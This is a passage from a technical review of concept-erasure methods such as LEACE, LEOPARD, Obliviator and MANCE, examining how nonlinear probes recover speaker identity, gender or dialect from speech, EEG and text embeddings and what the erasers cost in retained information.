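1. Reserve a group of speakers for fitting the eraser, and keep them out of all later steps except the software check in step 5. To test the removal of speaker identity, train and test the probe on different recordings from a second group. For gender or accent, use different speakers to train and test the probe as well, so that it cannot succeed by memorising which label belongs to each voice.

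2. Assign whole recordings to one set or another, not individual frames. Neighbouring frames share sounds, background noise and a microphone, and a probe may recognise the recording instead of the speaker. Where possible, use recordings from different days and rooms. If the concept is the room, the test should include rooms that were absent from the fitting data.

3. Choose the layer and the number of directions on a separate validation set. Otherwise the final score will partly reflect choices made to suit the test data.

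4. Train one probe on the original embeddings of the second group and a new one on the edited embeddings. A probe trained before the edit may fail only because the embeddings have moved. Report both scores next to the chance level, and add a nonlinear probe if the people who receive the embeddings could use one.

5. Train a linear probe on the eraser's own fitting data only as a check on the software. After exact LEACE, its output should be constant.

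6. Repeat the test with random directions in place of the eraser's directions, deleting the same number and, if possible, the same amount of variance. One random draw can be unrepresentative. Naowarat and colleagues averaged over five, and the language-model experiments in *LEACE* used a new random subspace for each batch of text.

7. Measure a task that should survive, on the same test recordings. For speech this could be phone accuracy with a new probe, or the word error rate of a frozen recogniser. These measure different kinds of damage, because only the new probe can adapt to the edited embeddings.

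8. Test single frames and pooled embeddings separately. Pooling can expose a small offset that is present in every frame, but it can also hide information concentrated in a few frames, such as the gender cues at the start and end of a recording. If the eraser will edit frames, fit it on frames, then average the edited frames and train another probe on the averages.

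## What nonlinear probes recover after linear erasure

In the tests on new speakers, HuBERT embeddings leaked largely because the new speakers' average embeddings differed from those of the speakers used to fit the eraser. A concept can also leak when the class averages are exactly equal. After LEACE, the classes may still differ in their spread, in the correlations between their components and in the shape of their distributions, and a nonlinear probe can use any of these differences. Researchers have measured such leakage in text and in recordings of brain activity, where it ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, but there is hardly any direct evidence for audio.

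### Two concepts that survive LEACE

Suppose an embedding has two independent components, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product. The class is then 1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both components average 0 within each class, so their cross-covariance with the label is zero. LEACE therefore has no direction to remove and returns every embedding unchanged. A nonlinear probe can still recover the class every time by multiplying the two components.

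These classes have the same means and variances. They differ only in correlation, because the two components always agree in one class and always disagree in the other.

Classes can also differ in spread. Suppose speakers A and B are equally common, and one component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for both, but with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 2 for B. LEACE again changes nothing. Values far from zero are more likely to come from B, so a sensible rule is to guess B whenever the absolute value is large enough. The best cut is where the two bell curves cross:

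e^(−x²/2) = ½ e^(−x²/8), which gives x² = (8/3) log 2, or |x| ≈ 1.36.

This rule correctly classifies 83% of A's frames and 50% of B's, or about 66% overall. Equal means do not limit accuracy, so even a single threshold on x could reach 58%.

Combining frames makes the remaining speaker information much easier to detect. With ten independent frames from the same speaker, the best rule adds up their squared values and guesses speaker B if the sum exceeds 18.5, which is right about 93% of the time. Neighbouring frames of real speech are correlated, so the same accuracy would take more than ten of them.

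Averaging the ten frames first would hide most of this. The average has a standard deviation of 0.32 for A and 0.63 for B, still a ratio of 1 to 2, so the best rule is again right only 66% of the time. A nonlinear probe on pooled embeddings can therefore miss information that is detectable from the individual frames taken together. Speaker-recognition networks such as ECAPA-TDNN do not have this weakness, because they pool the standard deviation of the frames as well as the mean.

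### How the next layer makes a trace linear again

A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turned a difference in spread into a difference in means in the earlier example with nouns and verbs. It does the same to speakers A and B, whose means after ReLU are about 0.40 and 0.80.

Two ReLU units are enough to recover the product concept completely. One applies ReLU to x₁ + x₂ and the other to −x₁ − x₂. For (1, 1) they output 2 and 0, for (−1, −1) they output 0 and 2, and for the remaining two embeddings both output 0. Their sum is therefore 2 for one class and 0 for the other, so a linear probe on their outputs can separate the classes without error.

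A frozen network can restore erased information even though it was never trained to undo the erasure. Its layers have thousands of units, and any unit whose input has a different spread in the two classes is likely to restore a difference in means. This is probably how gender information returned in the early layers of the speech recognisers after Krishnan and colleagues erased it.

### Identity in recordings of brain activity

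The closest published parallel to speaker identity comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) used three pretrained EEG models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, to compute one embedding for every five seconds of recording. They then used LEACE, with one label per person, to remove identity from the embeddings.

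Before erasure, a linear probe identified the person with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each person) of between 59.0% and 99.5%. Afterwards it scored 5.3% or less, which was no better than guessing for any combination of model and dataset. An MLP with one hidden layer gave a different picture for REVE:

| MLP accuracy after LEACE | Guessing | LaBraM | CBraMod | REVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
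| Mental arithmetic (36 people) | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Alzheimer's disease (65 people) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| Sleep deprivation (36 people) | 2.8% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 56.4% |
| Stress (17 people) | about 6% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 40.0% |

On the sleep data, the linear probe identified the person from REVE's edited embeddings 1.1% of the time, and the MLP did so 56.4% of the time. A hospital that tested only with the linear probe would have concluded that the embeddings were anonymous.

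The linear scores are suspiciously low. On the mental arithmetic data they were 0.0% for all three models, although guessing would give 2.8%. Fitting the erasers on the training and test windows together would explain this, because each person's offsets in the two sets would then be opposite, as in the speaker tests of Liu and colleagues. The same effect may have lowered some of the MLP scores, so the near-chance results for LaBraM and CBraMod are weaker evidence of erasure than they look. REVE's 56.4% is, if anything, more striking, because it may have been lowered too.

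Lin and colleagues list five ways in which REVE's design differs from that of the other two models but do not claim to know which matters. The model can't be the whole explanation, because REVE leaked far more on the sleep data than on the arithmetic data. Both datasets have 36 people, so LEACE removed 35 directions each time. The sleep data has about 117 windows per person, compared with 47 in the arithmetic data, so the MLP may have had more to learn from.

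An MLP probe may also partly recognise recording sessions, not only people. Each person in the sleep data has one recording made after normal sleep and one made after a night without sleep. LEACE moves the average of a person's windows to the overall mean, but the two recordings could still lie on opposite sides of that mean, and an MLP can learn both positions. This is a guess, but it would apply equally to speakers with several recordings. Testing the probe on a session left out of its training data would settle it.

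Linear erasure was still useful in this study. On the arithmetic data, a linear classifier that judged whether a person was resting or calculating improved by 6 to 12 percentage points after LEACE removed identity. Differences between people had been interfering with the classification, and those that an MLP might still find did not affect a linear classifier.

### Gender and dialect in text embeddings

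The text results are less favourable to LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used it as a baseline for a nonlinear eraser of their own. They trained MLPs on the edited embeddings and averaged the accuracy over five runs:

| Embeddings and concept | Guessing | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: African-American or Standard American English | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
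| Biographies: gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Word vectors: male or female association | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Word vectors: male, female or neutral | 33.3% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

On the tweets, where dialect serves as a label for race, LEACE removed one of 300 directions, and the MLP kept 91% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 98% on the biographies.

Estimation error can explain very little of this. The training set had about 260,000 biographies, enough to estimate the difference between two class means quite precisely. A linear probe that Naowarat and colleagues trained on similar embeddings reached only 58.6% after LEACE. The splits differ, so the comparison is rough, but the nonlinear probe scored 40 percentage points higher, so most of the remaining information is almost certainly nonlinear.

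Erasure did make gender harder to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings and trains a probe as the labels arrive. For 100,000 biographies, erasure raised the description length from 2,700 bits to 15,700. Sending the labels without using the embeddings would take about 100,000 bits, so even after erasure the embeddings reduced the number of bits needed by about 84%.

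MLPs trained to classify the tweets as happy or sad treated the two dialects more similarly after LEACE. The gaps in how often they assigned each label to the two dialects added up to 0.26 before erasure and 0.17 after, while accuracy stayed at about 76%. A nonlinear classifier trained for another purpose may therefore rely less on the concept, even though a probe trained to find it still can. This helps somewhat with fairness but not with privacy, because a recipient who wants to know the dialect can train a probe for it.

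### Reverberation, loudness and brightness in CLAP

The 2026 study of CLAP embeddings by Martel and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes on attributes of sound, without erasing anything. The most flexible probe was a kernel probe, which predicts from a clip's similarity to each training clip. The table gives the share of variance explained on test clips, first for the linear probe and then the kernel probe. A score of 0 is as good as always guessing the average.

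| Attribute | Single notes | Speech | Unmastered songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation time | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Loudness | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Spectral centroid, in hertz | 0.43 / 0.85 | below −1 / 0.89 | below −1 / 0.60 |
| Spectral centroid, in semitones | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.70 |

Reverberation and loudness are encoded almost linearly, but the spectral centroid in hertz (roughly, how bright a sound is) is not. The last row gives the centroid on a logarithmic scale, which a linear probe predicts fairly well for notes and speech. Martel and colleagues found the same two patterns in eight other audio models, except that models designed to ignore amplitude contain no loudness information.

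A score below −1 means that the squared error was more than twice that of always guessing the average. A linear probe can match that guess by setting its weights to zero. Such a low score on tens of thousands of clips therefore suggests that training did not converge, perhaps because the target values were in the thousands.

The results for white noise support this reading. The linear probe explained 97% of the variance in semitones but failed in hertz. The target frequencies ranged from 500 to 5,000 Hz, and over that range a frequency and its logarithm have a correlation of about 0.96 if the values are evenly spread. A weighted sum that predicts one must also predict the other fairly well, so the embeddings probably contain more linear information about the centroid in hertz than the table suggests.

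Nobody appears to have run LEACE on these attributes, but it would most likely find a nonzero covariance with all of them and remove one direction for each. For the centroid, the choice of scale would matter, because removing the covariance with the value in hertz does not remove the covariance with its logarithm. Giving LEACE both versions as labels would remove both covariances, but it would also remove a second direction.

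LEACE could leave substantial information about reverberation and loudness in the embeddings, even though both are nearly linear. In the biographies, linear and nonlinear probes both predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy before erasure, and an MLP still reached 98.6% after LEACE. An embedding can hold the same information in both linear and nonlinear form, and finding out whether it does requires training a nonlinear probe after the edit.

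An eraser for reverberation or loudness that was fitted on one kind of audio might also work on another, since Martel and colleagues found similar directions for these attributes across datasets. The directions for the logarithmic centroid differed a great deal, so an eraser for it fitted on speech would probably remove little of that information from music.

### How strong a probe to use

When one probe fails to recover a concept, another may still succeed. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found this in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* when they tested a simplified version of their nonlinear eraser. MLPs trained on the edited embeddings performed at chance, but an SVM with a radial basis function kernel reached about 80%.

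This kind of SVM classifies an embedding by its distances to training examples, and with the narrow kernel Akbari and colleagues used, only close neighbours count. Fitting it is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, as an MLP's can. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the MLPs, the MLPs' accuracy rose to about the level of the SVM's, so the information had been there and the MLPs had failed to learn it. The eraser in this test was a neural network, not LEACE, but whatever the eraser, a probe can miss information that is still there.

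The reported accuracy is now the highest among ten probes: three MLPs with different random starting weights and seven SVMs with different settings. An MLP with five hidden layers recovered less information than these ten did, so a bigger network is not necessarily a better test. A set of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) also recovered less.

Akbari and colleagues also look at the probe's accuracy on its training data. If a flexible classifier cannot memorise the labels, the classes probably overlap closely. They advise against judging erasure from two-dimensional plots, like those of the Eta-WavLM embeddings, because these often distort the distances between points.

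No set of probes can rule out every trace of a concept, so a developer can report only which probes failed to recover it. Suppose the concept is the product of 20 components instead of two, each −1 or 1. Every product of up to 19 components then has the same average in both classes, so by the theorem of Quirke and Belrose no polynomial of degree 19 or lower can beat a constant guess. Multiplying all 20 components still gives the class every time. Real embeddings are unlikely to encode a speaker this way.

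For speech, a reasonable set of probes would include an MLP, a kernel SVM and a probe that receives both the mean and the standard deviation of each component over a recording. Kernel methods become slow with many examples, so the SVM would have to use a sample of frames. Martel and colleagues limited their kernel probe to 10,000 clips and found that using 100,000 on their largest dataset made no real difference.

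Anyone who reports the best of several probes should use validation data to choose it. With two equally common classes and 200 test recordings, a useless probe scores 50% on average, but the best of ten independent such probes would score about 55% by luck.

### The missing tests on audio

Krishnan and colleagues appear to have published the only test of LEACE on speech embeddings that uses a nonlinear probe, and it concerns gender. No such test seems to exist for speaker identity or environmental sounds. Naowarat and colleagues used only linear probes, so a nonlinear probe might find speaker information beyond the 54.4% leakage they report.

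Other erasure methods in audio are also usually tested with linear probes. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) rewrote the embeddings of HuBERT and Whisper as combinations of 6,144 features, with only a few active at a time. They then switched off the features most useful for recognising gender, noise, accent or emotion. To remove accent, they had to switch off about 2,000 features. They checked the result with logistic regression, which cannot show whether an MLP would still recognise the accent.

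The gap also matters for general audio embeddings, because an attacker can use them to identify speakers even though they were built for other purposes. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an attacker with a single two-second clip of each speaker's voice reached a balanced accuracy of 72% on unedited embeddings from CLAP, and between 43% and 52% on unedited embeddings from PANNs, AST and YAMNet.

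The earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues on the spread of speakers' frames, and by Kamper and colleagues on voice conversion, suggest that voices leave nonlinear traces. Neither group used LEACE or measured how well an MLP or a kernel SVM could identify the speaker afterwards.

A small experiment could test this directly. LEACE could be fitted on some of the recordings from 40 known speakers, and several nonlinear probes trained on those same recordings after erasure, when the speakers' means are equal. If a probe then identifies the speakers in separate recordings, it must be using the spread, correlations or shape of their distributions. Repeating the test with LEACE fitted on other people would show how much more the probes recover when the eraser was not fitted on the speakers being identified.

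## Erasers built against nonlinear probes, and their cost

To stop every possible probe, an eraser must give all classes the same distribution of embeddings, not just the same mean. Several groups have attempted this since 2022. On text embeddings, the best of their erasers bring nonlinear probes close to chance accuracy, but they also destroy more of the other information than LEACE does. No proof applies to the erasers that training actually produces.

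### Kernel erasure and the encryption argument

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. Each kernel corresponds to a list of nonlinear features, such as all products of two components, and a linear classifier that uses these features is a nonlinear classifier of the embeddings. Kernel erasure applies linear erasure to these features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) did this by training a projection against a predictor, as RLACE does. This protected the concept from classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still predict it.

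An example with a single component x shows why. Suppose x is −1 or 1 with equal probability in class A. In class B, x is 0 with probability 3/4, −2 with probability 1/8, and 2 with probability 1/8. Then x averages 0 and x² averages 1 in both classes, so an eraser with a quadratic kernel has nothing to remove. But (x² − 1)² is always 0 in class A and either 1 or 9 in class B, so a classifier whose kernel includes fourth powers can separate the classes without error.

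Belrose and colleagues conjectured in *LEACE* that no general eraser can stop nonlinear probes, preserve the other information and be practical to compute. Their argument relies on encryption. Suppose part of an embedding is the speaker's name, encrypted with fresh randomness for each recording. Without the key, no practical test would show that this part is related to the speaker, but a probe that contains the key can read the name. A general eraser would have to break the encryption to find the name, or delete everything that might hide one. Speech models are unlikely to encrypt anything, so the conjecture doesn't rule out erasers that work on ordinary embeddings against the probes people use.

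### From equal means to equal covariances

The obvious next step after the means is to equalise the classes' covariance matrices, which describe spread and correlation. By the theorem of Quirke and Belrose, no quadratic predictor can then beat a constant guess. For two classes with covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, an affine eraser with matrix P has to satisfy

P(Σ₁ − Σ₀)Pᵀ = 0.

Equalising the class covariances removes many more dimensions than equalising the means. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated components. The first has variance 2 in class 1 and variance 1 in class 0, and the second has the reverse. Their sum has variance 3 in both classes, so an eraser can keep it but must delete the other dimension. In general, if the difference between the class covariance matrices, Σ₁ − Σ₀, is invertible, P can keep at most half of the dimensions. The difference is almost always invertible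 when the matrices are estimated from real embeddings, so exact matching would delete at least 384 of the 768 dimensions in the smaller HuBERT.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, use a low-compute approximation called CovMatch, which follows LEACE by deleting only the two directions along which the two covariance matrices differ most. They tested it on 13 language models and three concepts, namely gender, safety, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each of these 39 settings also had a control task, such as predicting profession, on which accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 3 percentage points. After LEACE, a small MLP still predicted the concept 18.6 points above the majority-class rate on average. With CovMatch the gap was 8.9 points, excluding one setting where control accuracy fell too far. Much of what the MLP had used was apparently a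 difference in spread along very few directions.

If the label of every input is known, a separate map for each class can match the classes' covariances exactly without deleting anything. But a map that deletes nothing can be reversed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) demonstrated this on a language model's embeddings of toxic and harmless prompts. MiMiC, which gives one class the mean and covariance of the other, lowered a new probe's accuracy on toxicity from 86.8% to 71.3%, against a chance level of 50%. Undoing the map with its known formula returned accuracy to 84.9%. An attacker can't reverse LEACE this way, because a projection sends many embeddings to the same point.

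### LEOPARD: comparing whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger designed LEOPARD, an eraser that is also a projection but takes account of more than means and covariances. It measures the difference between two classes by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are random embeddings from one class, b and b′ are random embeddings from the other, and k is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two classes have the same distribution, two embeddings from different classes are on average as similar as two from the same class, and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only in this case.

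The user chooses r, the number of dimensions to keep. LEOPARD represents the projection as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and adjusts U by gradient descent to lower the MMD. A penalty keeps the columns close to unit length and close to perpendicular. After training, LEOPARD replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. For a concept with more than two classes, it sums the MMD² over every pair of classes.

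LEOPARD erases a concept more thoroughly when LEACE is applied first. On BERT embeddings of biographies, with 250 of the 768 dimensions kept, an MLP predicted gender with 88.2% accuracy after LEOPARD alone and 59.7% after an orthogonal version of LEACE followed by LEOPARD. Always guessing the majority gender would give 53.5%. The MMD apparently handles strong linear signals poorly, and LEACE removes them exactly. The combination also lowered accuracy on profession further, to 70.1%, compared with 77.4% for LEOPARD alone.

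A projection can only delete directions, so it has to delete many when a concept is present in many of them. An older method, KRaM (kernelized rate-distortion maximization, 2023), avoids this restriction by training an MLP to edit the embeddings so that those within each class spread out. The evidence for both LEOPARD and KRaM is purely empirical. An MMD of zero on the whole population would mean that no probe could recover the concept, but LEOPARD only lowers an estimate from a finite sample, and its final projection may not bring even that estimate to zero.

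### Obliviator: repeated reduction of dependence

Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix between kernel features of the embedding and of the label. The same sum computed without kernels is zero exactly when the embeddings linearly guard the concept. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the label are fully independent.

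Kernel erasure edits a fixed set of kernel features. Obliviator instead edits the embedding first and measures dependence on kernel features of the result. This problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator works in rounds:

1. Train a small neural network to transform the embeddings. The training lowers the HSIC between the network's output and the concept, and keeps the HSIC between the output and the original embeddings high.
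2. Among nonlinear functions of the output that have zero covariance with the concept, find those most strongly related to the original embeddings and to the input of the current round.
3. Use the values of these functions as the input to the next round.

If labels for a task are available, the first two steps can also preserve information about that task. Akbari and colleagues call this supervised erasure.

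The rounds are necessary. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without them, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off above chance and began to oscillate. Erasure also slows as accuracy nears chance. On the biographies, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output may have fewer components than the original embedding, so the next layer of a frozen network may be unable to accept it. Obliviator therefore suits an organisation that releases embeddings better than a researcher who wants to test whether a speech recogniser uses gender.

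As with LEOPARD, training minimises an estimate, and the evidence that a concept is gone comes from probes, here MLPs and kernel SVMs.

### MANCE: small edits among real embeddings

Real embeddings fill only a small part of the space available to them. Avitan and colleagues suppose that they lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold, and that an edit which moves an embedding off this surface is likely to damage other information. Their method, MANCE, published in July 2026, therefore moves each embedding only in directions in which real embeddings vary:

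1. Train an MLP to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which a small change to each embedding would affect the prediction most.
2. Find the embedding's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited embeddings, and use PCA to find the main directions in which they vary.
3. Project the direction from step 1 onto these local directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
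4. Remove some of the embedding's component along the result, moving it by at most a fixed fraction of its average distance to its neighbours.
5. Repeat, training a new MLP every eight rounds.

The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and CovMatch. It met the same 3-point limit on damage to the control task in 37 of the 39 text settings, and in those 37 it reduced average leakage to 0.0 points above the majority-class rate. A version that started with LEACE alone met the limit in all 39 settings but left 1.0 point. To test the manifold idea, Avitan and colleagues also ran MANCE++ with steps of similar size in unrestricted directions. This left 9.8 points and met the limit in only 30 settings, so restricting the directions seems to matter a great deal.

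These results probably overstate somewhat how well the erasure works. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues report the round whose leakage is closest to chance, and they choose that round on the same test data they use to score it. With 2,400 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so picking the best of many rounds can hide a small leak. The probe is also an MLP, like the classifier that guides the edits. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they measure leakage with only one type of probe and offer no guarantee.

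The comparison with Obliviator is also unclear, because one of the paper's tables counts Obliviator as meeting the limit in all 39 settings, with an average leakage of 4.0 points, while another counts only 13 settings, with zero leakage.

### An autoencoder with a proof for the ideal case

The method that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026 is a conditional autoencoder, made of two networks. The encoder turns an embedding x into a code z. The decoder receives z together with the true concept label c and tries to reconstruct x. Since the decoder gets the label for free, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

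mean squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c),

where a larger λ gives stronger erasure. Afterwards the user keeps only the code, and the encoder can process new embeddings whose label is unknown.

The theory assumes that two independent parts determine each embedding: the concept C and everything else, U. If the code Z is a function of the embedding X and is independent of C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

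The left side is how much information the code holds about the embedding. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the embedding when only the concept is known, and it depends only on the data. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the code is also known. If the decoder reconstructs every embedding perfectly, the second term is zero, and no other code that is independent of the concept can hold more information about the embedding. Under the assumptions, this maximum is all of the information in U.

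The theorem guarantees that little other information is lost, but it assumes the independence that prevents probes from recovering the concept. Simai and colleagues say that training is not guaranteed to reach either condition, so the result does not refute the conjecture in *LEACE*.

They also tested independence directly on tweets, with dialect as the concept. They computed the HSIC between code and label on new data and compared it with its value after shuffling the labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of 20 from another, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. The codes therefore still contain traces of the dialect, though much weaker ones than the original embeddings, where the test detected dependence every time.

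### What the erasers cost on shared data

The biographies are the most widely used test. All rows in the table below use BERT embeddings, and in each row the same kind of probe predicts both gender and profession. "Small MLP" is the default MLP in the software library scikit-learn, and "deep MLP" has five hidden layers. Rows with different probes aren't comparable, because a stronger probe predicts both gender and profession more accurately.

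| Eraser | Probe | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small MLP | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | Small MLP | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| KRaM | Small MLP | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD (150 dimensions kept) | Small MLP | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD (50 dimensions kept) | Small MLP | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | Deep MLP | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Deep MLP | about 56% | about 61% |
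| Conditional autoencoder | Deep MLP | about 56% | about 74% |
| Conditional autoencoder | Kernel SVM | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Conditional autoencoder | Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% |
| Always guessing the most common class | | 53.5–53.7% | 30–34% |

LEACE hardly affects accuracy on profession, while the nonlinear erasers nearly hide gender but reduce profession accuracy by widely varying amounts. With the small MLP, LEOPARD keeps 14 points more profession accuracy than KRaM at a similar level of leakage. With the deep MLP, the conditional autoencoder keeps 13 points more than Obliviator, even though Obliviator, unlike the autoencoder, had the profession labels. Simai and colleagues ran that comparison themselves and report the best of five training runs for each method.

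On tweets, where the concept is dialect and the task is to predict sentiment, the order of LEOPARD and KRaM is reversed. The rows below use two kinds of embeddings and two versions of the dataset, so each has its own chance levels, given in brackets:

| Eraser | Embeddings and probe | Dialect | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepMoji, small MLP | 88.0% (50%) | 75.8% (50%) |
| KRaM | DeepMoji, small MLP | 53.7% (50%) | 73.9% (50%) |
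| LEACE, then LEOPARD (75 of 300 dimensions kept) | DeepMoji, small MLP | 73.3% (50%) | 73.5% (50%) |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD (15 of 300 dimensions kept) | DeepMoji, small MLP | 57.2% (50%) | 70.2% (50%) |
| Conditional autoencoder | BERT, MLP with four layers | 64.1% (63.1%) | 67.2% (54.6%) |
| Conditional autoencoder | BERT, kernel SVM | 63.8% (63.1%) | 65.4% (54.6%) |

KRaM hides the dialect better than LEOPARD and preserves more information about sentiment. LEOPARD deletes three quarters of the dimensions and still leaves the dialect fairly easy to predict. Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that a linear projection is too limited for a concept encoded the way dialect is. The best eraser for one concept may not be the best for another.

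### Speaker removal in audio

The papers that introduced LEOPARD, Obliviator, MANCE and the conditional autoencoder all test their methods on text, and the MANCE paper also uses photographs of faces, but none uses audio. Most of their concepts have two classes, while a speech corpus may have hundreds of speakers. LEOPARD would have to compare 780 pairs of classes for 40 speakers and 686,206 pairs for the 1,172 speakers that Naowarat and colleagues used to fit LEACE. Avitan and colleagues describe MANCE only for two classes and suggest a separate probe for each class when there are more. The conditional autoencoder would need only a longer list of labels, but nobody knows whether its codes would hide the voices of people absent from its training data.

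Speech researchers more often train the encoder itself to discard speaker information. For example, *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, November 2026) describes a sensor that detects whether an office is in use. A small network on the device turns each second of sound into 32 numbers and sends them to a server, which uses them to detect sounds made by people, such as typing or coughing. To hide who is speaking, the researchers trained the network with a gradient reversal layer against an adversary trained to identify 251 speakers.

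They then attacked the result with a new classifier, a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence of vectors from an utterance. They trained it on 1,319 labelled utterances from 40 people who were not in the encoder's training data, and tested it on 1,301 other utterances from the same people. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Data sent to the server each second | Speaker identified | Sex identified | Detection of human sounds (AUROC) |
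|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numbers, no adversary | 68.6% | 75.3% | 0.869 |
| 32 numbers, strong adversary | 55.3% | 60.1% | 0.874 |
| 8 numbers, no adversary | 46.6% | 66.7% | 0.859 |
| 8 numbers, strong adversary | 33.6% | 85.5% | 0.740 |

Adversarial training removed some speaker information and barely worsened detection, but the attacker still identified the speaker of more than half of the utterances. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same weakness in text eight years earlier. Sending fewer numbers worked better than adversarial training. When 8 numbers were sent, adding adversarial training raised the accuracy of identifying sex from 66.7% to 85.5%, against a majority-class rate of 53.0%. Hiding one attribute can therefore expose a related one, though Chae and Son trained each version only once.

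The adversary was also weaker than the attacker. It received only the mean and maximum of each component over the seconds that contained speech, while the attacker could also use the order of those seconds. Chae and Son suggest that an adversary as powerful as the attacker might have removed more speaker information. But the attacker had clean recordings made close to the microphone and labelled examples of every speaker, which an eavesdropper in a real office might lack. Chae and Son give no formal guarantee and advise assuming that the transmitted data can be used to identify speakers, even though their attempts to reconstruct the speech recovered at most 1% of the words from any of these versions.

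## When the erased concept is correlated with what must be kept

Erasing a concept also removes some information that is correlated with it in the data, and a better erasure method cannot prevent this loss. In speech data, a person's gender, accent and often diagnosis are the same in every recording of them. Removing all linear information about speaker identity therefore removes linear information about these traits too.

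### Traits that are fixed for each speaker

Suppose LEACE removes speaker identity S completely, so that every speaker's mean embedding equals the overall mean. Let G be any trait that is fixed for each speaker. The mean embedding of a group is a weighted average of its speakers' means, so after erasure

E[X′ | G = g] = Σₛ P(S = s | G = g) · E[X′ | S = s]
= Σₛ P(S = s | G = g) · E[X′]
= E[X′].

If a trait is constant within each person, erasing identity also leaves that trait linearly guarded on the fitting data, even though the eraser was fitted without labels for it. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how much erasing identity reduces task performance only for tasks whose labels vary within a person, such as rest versus mental arithmetic.

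If a clinic erased its patients' identities from embeddings in this way, it could no longer train a linear classifier to recognise a diagnosis from them. But if identity is kept, a detector can identify a speaker and output the label that speaker had in training. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) found that most speech-based depression detectors were very accurate when the same people appeared in the training and test data, but much worse when the speakers did not overlap. Adversarial training lowered one model's speaker identification accuracy to 67.3%, but its accuracy on depression stayed at 94.8%.

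Erasing identity is less of a problem when a condition comes and goes, because the same patient can supply recordings with and without it. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) used adversarial training to hide speaker identity in a system that detects flare-ups of lung disease. In one test on unseen speakers, speaker accuracy fell from 69% to 55%, close to the chance level of 50%, while the medical classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.60. The classifier was already weak, so its performance had little room to fall.

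### Hiding gender while keeping identity

Speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person, has the opposite requirement. The embedding must identify the speaker but should not reveal gender, age or accent. If it identifies the speaker perfectly, it cannot be independent of gender, because anyone who has a labelled recording of that person can look the gender up. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for faces. An eraser can protect only people for whom the attacker has no labelled example. Randomly assigned membership numbers give the same kind of protection, since they identify people without revealing a stranger's gender.

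In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured this loss for speech. They trained an encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered excerpts of the same recording, using 11,209 English speakers from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. They added three adversaries, for gender, age and accent, each behind a gradient reversal layer. They repeated the experiment on 1,024 speakers from a collection by the audio company Sonos.

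| Adversary weight λ | Common Voice: verification AUROC | Common Voice: gender, linear probe | Sonos: verification AUROC | Sonos: gender, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.82 or 0.87 | 89.7% | 0.737 | 81.7% |
| 1 | 0.743 | 85.4% | 0.595 | 56.3% |
| 2 | 0.734 | 80.9% | 0.580 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.621 | 67.5% | 0.563 | 53.2% |

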